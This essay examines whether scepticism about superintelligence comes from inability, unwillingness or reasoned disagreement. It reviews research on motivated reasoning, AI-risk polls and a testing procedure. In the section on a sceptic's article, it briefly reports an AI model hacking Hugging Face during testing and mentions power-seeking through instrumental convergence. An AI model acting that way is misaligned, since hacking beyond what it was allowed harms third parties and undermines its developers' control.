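Unwillingness often works through motivated reasoning, which is weighing evidence to reach the conclusion one wants. Political scientists have studied it far more than AI researchers have. In the United States, supporters of the president's party tend to report a better economy than its opponents do. Unemployment fell from 7.1% in 1980 to 5.5% in 1988, under a Republican president. In 1988, over 80% of strong Republicans said it had improved, but only about 30% of strong Democrats did.

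Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015), in *You Cannot be Serious*, tested whether people believe such answers. In 2004 and 2008, when the Republican George W. Bush was president, they asked national samples about unemployment, the federal debt and similar facts, with a time limit to stop people looking things up. They offered some participants $1 or $2 for each correct answer. They measured bias as the share of errors that suited the participant's party minus the share that did not.

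| Answers from party supporters | Unpaid | Paid |
|---|---|---|
| Errors that suited their party | 39.6% | 34.8% |
| Correct | 32.3% | 36.5% |
| Errors that did not suit their party | 28.1% | 28.7% |
| Bias | 11.5 points | 6.1 points |

Paying people a dollar doesn't teach them the unemployment rate, so nearly half of the bias came from people who could have given a less partisan answer but did not bother, or did not want to. In 2008 the researchers also tried telling people that accuracy was really important. Bias was 9.9 points with no prompt, 3.8 with payment and 3.4 with the appeal, so this kind of unwillingness seems fairly easy to overcome. These estimates are imprecise, though. The overall reduction of 5.4 points has a standard error of 2.6, so the true effect could be close to zero or as large as 10 points.

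Bullock, Gerber and colleagues found in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (2015) that small payments for correct answers reduced partisan gaps by more than half. The gaps shrank further when people were also paid for admitting they did not know. A review, *Partisan Bias in Surveys* (2019), concluded that partisan differences in survey answers often do not reflect sincere differences in belief.

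Prior and colleagues found that payments and appeals made no difference to people who knew little about politics in general, presumably because they had no better answer to give. When the questions mentioned President Bush by name, the effect of the incentives fell by about half, although that drop could be due to chance. Anyone who uses this method to ask about superintelligence would be wise to leave out the names of companies and famous executives.

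Paying people does much less to reduce their mistakes in reasoning. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2021), in *Cognitive Biases*, gave 1,236 college students in Nairobi problems that people commonly get wrong, for instance because they ignore how rare something is or stick too closely to the first number they hear. The highest payment was more than a month's income. The students took 40% longer to answer when that much was at stake, but their performance improved very slightly or not at all.

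These students evidently wanted the right answer and could not find it, as we would expect if they were unable rather than unwilling. But the experiment only shows what they could do that day, without help. The 20-minute lesson on card puzzles described earlier improved its students' judgment far more than the offer of a month's income did here. So when payment doesn't improve people's answers, we still can't tell whether they have reached a permanent limit or just haven't been taught how to solve the problem.

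One natural way to separate inability from unwillingness is to vary both teaching and incentives. Allen, Mahumane and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching and incentives*, did this in Mozambique with knowledge about COVID-19. They randomly assigned people to teaching, payment for correct answers, both or neither, and tested them several weeks later. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Incentives and Teaching to Improve Knowledge* (2023) reports that teaching and payment each raised scores alone. So people had lacked some facts, and also a reason to look for others they could have found. Nobody seems to have run the same design on beliefs about AI, although it would be fairly cheap.

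### Correcting the arithmetic of an epidemic

Getting a sum right doesn't always change how a person acts. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* describes research from March 2020 in which some American participants received three sentences of instruction. These warned that many people forget that the spread speeds up and said that cases were doubling every three days. Participants who received them described the past week's growth more accurately than a control group and were more supportive of social distancing.

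In another experiment, all participants learned the current number of cases and the three-day doubling time, then estimated the number 15 days later. Half of them first estimated the numbers after 3, 6, 9 and 12 days. Their final estimates were about 2.7 times as high as the others', and they gave more support to distancing and a lockdown. Everyone had the same facts, so the other half lacked only a prompt to work through them. A German study, *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures*, also found that teaching people about exponential growth reduced the error and increased consent to distancing.

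This is good evidence that inability does not explain the low estimates, since three sentences would not remove a limit of the human mind. It also shows that some of the opposition to distancing came from a mistake, though how much is less clear. Lammers and colleagues report that the changes in attitude were statistically significant (*p* = 0.019 and 0.024), but not how large they were in practical terms. They also measured attitudes immediately, when participants might still have been responding to a hint about the expected answer.

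Conservatives underestimated the growth of cases more than liberals did, and a bias that everyone shares can't explain that difference by itself. The researchers attribute the difference to President Trump's statements, which would make it partly a matter of information, but wishful thinking could also explain it.

The experiment could be adapted to superintelligence by asking people to extend a trend in AI capabilities one doubling at a time and then say how seriously they take the prospect. But health authorities had measured how fast cases doubled, and the virus was certain to keep spreading for at least a few more days, whereas informed people disagree about how long any trend in AI will last. An instructor who presents continued doubling as a fact is persuading people rather than finding out whether they are unable or unwilling to grasp the prospect. A fair version would teach the arithmetic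 for both constant doubling and a curve that levels off, and let people decide which to expect.

### Are clever people better at fooling themselves?

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, set out to test two explanations for public conflict over science, a dispute much like the one in this report. One is that people can't understand the evidence. The other is that they understand it well enough but protect their standing among people who share their values. An ordinary citizen's opinion has no effect on the climate, so she suffers no consequence if she is wrong about climate change, but she may lose friends if she disagrees with them about it.

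Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, gave 1,111 American adults the results of an invented study and asked what they implied. Some people read about a cream for skin rashes and others about a ban on carrying concealed handguns. The numbers were the same for both topics, and the researchers swapped the column headings for half of each group so that the correct answer was reversed. *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data* gives an example of this type of problem:

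| | Crime rose | Crime fell |
|---|---|---|
| Cities with the ban | 223 | 75 |
| Cities without it | 107 | 21 |

Crime fell in 75 of the 298 cities with the ban (25%) and in 21 of the 128 without it (16%), so the figures favour the ban. A hasty reader notices only that crime rose in 223 of the cities with the ban and concludes that bans are bad.

Most participants (59%) got the problem wrong. In the skin cream version, people who were better with numbers did better, and their politics made no difference. In the gun ban version, people were more likely to answer correctly when the correct answer suited their politics. This advantage was 25 percentage points among the less numerate and 45 among the highly numerate. Kahan and colleagues concluded that numerate people accepted the hasty answer when it suited their politics and checked the figures carefully when it didn't.

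If this is right, intelligence does not protect against unwillingness and may make it worse, as Turing expected of intellectual people. But the difference between 45 and 25 points had a margin of error of 16 points either way, so the finding was never very secure. *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) lists one independent team that reproduced the result, six that failed and three with mixed results. Its own test of 2,355 Americans used a panel that one of the original researchers had agreed was representative enough. Across five political topics, numerate people were more accurate whether or not the answer suited them. On gun control, the political bias was 19 points among the less numerate and only 2 among the more numerate, the opposite of the original pattern.

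The tally depends somewhat on what counts as a success. In *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning*, Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2019) studied 746 Western Europeans and their views on immigration. They reported reproducing the effect but did not find that the most numerate were more polarised. Stagnaro and colleagues count the study among the failures.

The simpler finding, that people read data better when they like the answer, has held up. Stagnaro and colleagues found an advantage of 9.3 percentage points, which hardly changed when they controlled for prior beliefs about the topic. In *The effect of incentives on motivated numeracy amidst COVID-19*, Chung, Govindan and Pechenkina (2022) surveyed 3,050 Americans about mask mandates and also found that unpaid participants were more accurate when the data suited their politics. *Motivated reasoning about climate change* confirmed the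 bias for climate data but could not settle whether numeracy changes its direction.

Unwillingness moderately affects how people read evidence, but there is little reason to think that able sceptics are especially prone to it. This literature gives little support to the claim that clever critics of superintelligence are only using their cleverness to rationalise.

The design is more useful here than the disputed result. The skin cream version measures how well each kind of person handles the problem when nobody cares about the answer, and without it an investigator could not separate bad arithmetic from bias. Chung and colleagues refine the design by announcing the payment before people see the data. Payment announced afterwards can change which answer people report, but not how carefully they first read the figures.

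### "I can't imagine that"

People may not know whether they can't accept a claim or won't, so asking them may not settle the question. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to choose the best of four pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but 40% of shoppers chose the one on the far right and 12% the one on the far left. None mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and nearly all denied that it could have had any effect.

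Philosophers have run into the same difficulty in a dispute about fiction. Readers go along with talking animals and time travel, but they balk when a story requires them to accept an abhorrent moral judgment. In an example from Kendall Walton, a narrator states that Giselda was right to kill her baby because it was a girl. Most readers decide that the narrator is wrong rather than imagine a world in which the killing is right. Philosophers call this imaginative resistance.

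On one account, readers can't imagine what the story requires them to. Whether a killing is wrong depends on what happened and why, so an author can't leave those facts unchanged and declare the killing right, any more than she can describe five apples and declare that there are six. Tamar Gendler, in *The Puzzle of Imaginative Resistance* (2000), argued that readers are mostly unwilling rather than unable, because they suspect that the author wants them to apply the judgment to real people. As evidence she wrote a story in which God punishes some mathematicians by making 12 no longer the sum of 5 and 7. Readers seem to go along with this, although it is impossible, so impossibility alone doesn't produce resistance. Her critics can reply that readers of that story accept the words without imagining what they describe. Gendler later moved towards a more mixed account.

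David Hume had described the experience in 1757, in *Of the Standard of Taste*. He wrote of poems that approve of vicious conduct, "I cannot, nor is it proper I should, enter into such sentiments." He gave both inability and unwillingness as explanations and apparently felt no tension between them.

Experiments help only a little. Shen-yi Liao, Nina Strohminger and Chandra Sripada, in *Empirically Investigating Imaginative Resistance* (2014), found that people resist a repugnant claim less when it suits the genre of the story, as human sacrifice might suit a myth. Knowing that a story is a myth tells readers how its world works, and this may be what makes the claim possible to imagine. So the finding doesn't show that people who resisted the claim were merely unwilling to imagine it, even if a change of genre can't give anyone a new mental ability.

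Someone who says "I just can't imagine a machine running a government" is therefore reporting an experience that fits inability and unwillingness equally well. To help tell which it is, he can suppose for ten minutes that such a machine exists, and work out who would try to control it, what would happen to taxes, and what he would want to know about it. If he does this competently, he can represent the possibility well enough to reason about it, whatever the experience felt like. If he does it for a novel but refuses when the question is about next year's election, unwillingness becomes more likely, though he may only think the novel is a better use of his time.

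### What people believe, and what they want

Believing that superintelligence is possible is different from welcoming it, and people hold every combination of the two. Tegmark believes it is possible but does not want it, and told CBS News that if companies race without restriction to build billions of superintelligent robots, the chance of losing control in the next few decades is well above 50%. Mitchell is sceptical of present systems but sees clear benefits from AI in weather forecasting and drug design. Belief also does not determine what a person will do. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026 because he thought that it and OpenAI were gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, a lead researcher there, wrote in a related post that there was more than a 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade.

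Pollsters have more often asked what people want. In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults and reported that a combined 64% thought superhuman AI should either not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable or never be developed, while 5% supported fast development without regulation. The institute campaigns against superintelligence, so its questions deserve scrutiny, but an earlier poll had a similar result. In 2023, 63% of Americans in a survey by the Sentience Institute, which studies attitudes to AI and animals, supported banning AI that is smarter than humans.

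These answers don't show how many people think superintelligence will arrive. A person can support a ban on something she considers impossible, because she would lose nothing by it. The answers do count against a simple version of the unwillingness explanation, in which people who dread superintelligence protect themselves by denying it. If that were the usual reaction, we would expect most people who dislike the idea to dismiss the question, but a large majority chose restrictions instead. In a better survey, researchers would ask the same people how likely they think superintelligence is and how much they would like it. If dread causes denial, those who would like it least should give it the lowest probability, even after the researchers account for how much each person knows about AI.

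A few experiments have tested what changes people's minds. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed 10,800 people headlines about AI in three experiments. People were much more worried about immediate harms, such as biased decisions, than about human extinction. Headlines about catastrophe made them more concerned about it without reducing their concern about immediate harms.

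If a headline can raise someone's concern, she was capable of it. The result fits lack of exposure best, because she may not have thought much about the matter before. But it is weak evidence about anything lasting, since the researchers measured concern soon after people read the headlines, and concern is not the same as belief.

Even AI experts can lack exposure to the relevant ideas. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field's survey of 111 AI experts, found that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence (the tendency to seek power whatever the goal), and that the least concerned experts were the least familiar with concepts like this. This doesn't show that reading about these concepts would worry them, because people who are already worried read more about the subject, which would produce the same pattern.

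A 2023 exercise by the Forecasting Research Institute provides more direct evidence. Twenty-two people, half of them worried about AI and half sceptical, read and debated each other's arguments for several weeks. The worried group's median probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%, so the debate barely brought the groups closer. Yet the sceptics put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years at about 30%, compared with about 40% for the worried group. People who could not conceive of a dangerous superintelligence would be unlikely to give that answer. The groups disagreed mostly about how soon such an outcome could happen, which looks like reasoned disagreement, although either group may also have been defending a reputation. The groups were small and their members unusual,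 so the results are weak evidence about the general public.

### A sceptic with reasons

An article in Persuasion, an online magazine, responds to a call for an international treaty banning superintelligence. The writer, who says his career goes back nearly to the start of the computer revolution, rejects three claims that he thinks the case for a ban depends on: that intelligence can be measured and compared between machines and people, that machines will improve themselves without limit, and that they will form their own goals.

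He compares intelligence to beauty or virtue, and points out that passing the bar exam doesn't make a machine competent to practise law. The point about exams is good, and anyone who infers general ability from test scores should answer it. But it doesn't affect the outcome-based definition, under which a machine's legal ability would depend on the cases it won, not its exam results.

On self-improvement, he observes that programs have long translated and improved other programs. He sees a chatbot that writes code from an English request as the latest in a line of more convenient programming languages, all of which have still needed a programmer to specify what is wanted. He adds that almost every real process levels off. This is probably his strongest argument, and it is correct, but a process can level off at any height. Suppose the first round of self-improvement adds 10% of a system's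 original ability, and each later round adds a fraction *r* of what the previous one did. The total gain is then 10%/(1 − *r*). With *r* = 0.5 the system stops at 1.2 times its original ability, and with *r* = 0.99 it stops at 11 times. Only the second would alarm anyone, and deciding between them requires evidence about *r*.

He calls the idea that machines will decide to exterminate humanity preposterous. The two sides are partly addressing different claims, because the argument from instrumental convergence doesn't require a machine to adopt a new ultimate goal, only a subgoal that serves its existing one. CBS News also describes a recent incident in which an AI model that OpenAI was testing hacked the company Hugging Face. The incident shows that systems can do harmful things their makers did not want, though it is far from a decision to exterminate anyone.

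Even if he is wrong on all three points, inability is a poor explanation of his view. He accurately describes the scenario he rejects, divides it into premises and gives a reason against each. He also supports regulating AI and names dangers he takes seriously, including engineered viruses. He might be unwilling, and his references to "doomers" and science fiction are ungenerous. But rudeness is weak evidence of motive, since many people are rude about views they have refuted. The useful response is to ask him what he would expect to see if self-improvement were not levelling off.

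### How far one test should move us

Suppose an investigator is studying a group whose estimates of recent AI progress are well below what the evidence supports. She considers inability, unwillingness and reasoned disagreement equally likely explanations, and leaves out lack of exposure because the group has already had the relevant lessons. She then pays the group for accurate answers and checks whether their estimates move closer to the evidence.

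The numbers here are illustrative. She thinks the gap would shrink with probability 0.7 if the group is unwilling, and 0.2 under each of the other two explanations, since extra effort sometimes helps anyone. By Bayes' rule, the new probability of each explanation is its old probability times the probability of the result under that explanation, divided by the sum of these products for all three. Each explanation started at ⅓, so that factor cancels, and the new probability of unwillingness is 0.7/(0.2 + 0.7 + 0.2), or about 0.64.

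| Explanation | Before | Chance that the gap shrinks | After it shrinks | After it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inability | 0.33 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Unwillingness | 0.33 | 0.7 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| Reasoned disagreement | 0.33 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.42 |

Even a clear result leaves more than a one-in-three chance that unwillingness is the wrong explanation. If the gap doesn't shrink, inability and reasoned disagreement are still equally likely, because both would produce that outcome, so the result doesn't show that the group can't understand.

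Another test can break the tie. Suppose the members of the group assume the claim is true and reason from it competently, and the investigator gives this result a probability of 0.1 under inability, 0.5 under unwillingness and 0.9 under reasoned disagreement. Starting from the last column, the probabilities become 0.08 for inability, 0.16 for unwillingness and 0.76 for reasoned disagreement. This calculation assumes that the two tests are independent given the explanation, which is doubtful if, for example, the same tired participants did both on one afternoon.

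### When dissent counts as proof

Critics of the inability explanation can object that nothing a sceptic says could count as evidence against it. Its defenders can say that anyone who agrees that superintelligence is coming has seen the truth, and treat any disagreement as a sign of how hard superintelligence is for a human mind to grasp.

If dissent makes it more likely that a person is unable to grasp the matter, agreement must make it less likely. Suppose the probability that a certain person is unable is 0.5, and that he would dissent with probability 0.9 if unable and 0.6 if able. His dissent raises the probability of inability to 0.6, and his agreement would have lowered it to 0.2. Dissent is only weak evidence of inability here because able people often dissent too. Someone who claims that it is strong evidence must also claim that able people rarely dissent. That assumes the case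 for superintelligence is overwhelming, which is usually what is in dispute.

The objection refutes the inability explanation only when it is used carelessly. A defender who says in advance that a successful lesson, or a competent answer to "suppose it were true", would count against inability has made a claim that can be proved wrong. The unwillingness explanation has the same weakness and can be fixed the same way. "You only say that because you're afraid" is just as hard to answer as "You only say that because you can't see it", and sceptics who attribute all concern about AI to science fiction or a wish for attention are arguing in the same way.

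A related mistake is to assume that explaining why someone rejects a claim shows that she is wrong. A person who rejects the idea of superintelligence because she can't follow any argument for it may still be right.

### The proponents are human too

If no human can grasp a superintelligence, then neither can the people who say so, and it is fair to ask how they know. The strength of this objection depends on what they claim to know.

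The objection that the argument refutes itself fails against the modest claim that a superintelligence would have ideas beyond us, since people can believe that such ideas exist without grasping them, just as they can believe that bats have experiences without knowing what those are like. The objection is much more damaging to the claim that human minds can't take the prospect seriously, because the person making that claim takes it seriously with a human mind. If he says he is an exception, he should give some evidence that he is better able to do this than his critics and hasn't merely reached a different conclusion.

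The objection also applies to people who call a superintelligence unimaginable and then describe what it will do. Under Vingean uncertainty, a person can consistently expect a superintelligence to get its way without knowing how. But to predict that it will kill everyone, or cure every disease, she also has to know something about its goals, and calling it unimaginable doesn't provide that knowledge. The more detail proponents give, the less they can use human limits to excuse the gaps in their account.

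Proponents have motives too. A company that sells AI benefits if customers and investors think its systems will soon surpass everyone, a campaigner gains attention, and a person who has left a career over the danger would find it painful to conclude that there was none. These motives don't make proponents wrong, just as fear doesn't make a sceptic wrong, but an investigator who tests only sceptics will miss any unwillingness among proponents.

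### A procedure for one person or group

These steps put the cheap tests first. An investigator can stop as soon as the answer is clear enough for her purpose.

1. *Fix the claim.* "AI will outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks by 2040" is a claim that someone can reject for a reason. Ask separately how likely it is and how welcome it would be.
2. *Ask what would change their mind, and write it down.* A specific answer is a sign of reasoned disagreement. Someone who has no answer may never have thought about it, so this alone doesn't convict anyone of unwillingness.
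3. *Ask them to state the other side's case.* Have people who hold that view judge whether the statement is fair, without knowing who wrote it. A person who passes has both the exposure and the ability to follow the argument.
4. *Have them suppose the claim true and reason from it.* Give them an equally hard problem on a dull subject too, as Kahan did with the skin cream. If they do badly on both, the difficulty is probably with reasoning of that kind. If they do well on the dull one only, suspect unwillingness.
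5. *Teach whatever they lack, and test it a few weeks later.* Include the best arguments against the claim. If the lesson fails, try another teacher and a different explanation before concluding anything about their minds.
6. *Ask for accuracy, then pay for it.* Nobody can mark an answer about 2040 yet, so use questions with answers that are already known or will be within months, such as how a current system scored on a test. Announce the payment before showing any data. The result applies to those questions and only indirectly to the larger claim.
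7. *Show them a system that does what they said no machine would do.* Compare their reaction with what they wrote in the second step.
8. *Run the same tests on people who accept the claim.* Ask them to suppose it false, to state the sceptic's case and to say what would change their minds. If they do no better than the sceptics, a difference in ability can't be what divides them.
9. *Report a probability for each explanation.* For a group, report how many people seem to fit each one, since an average would describe nobody in particular.
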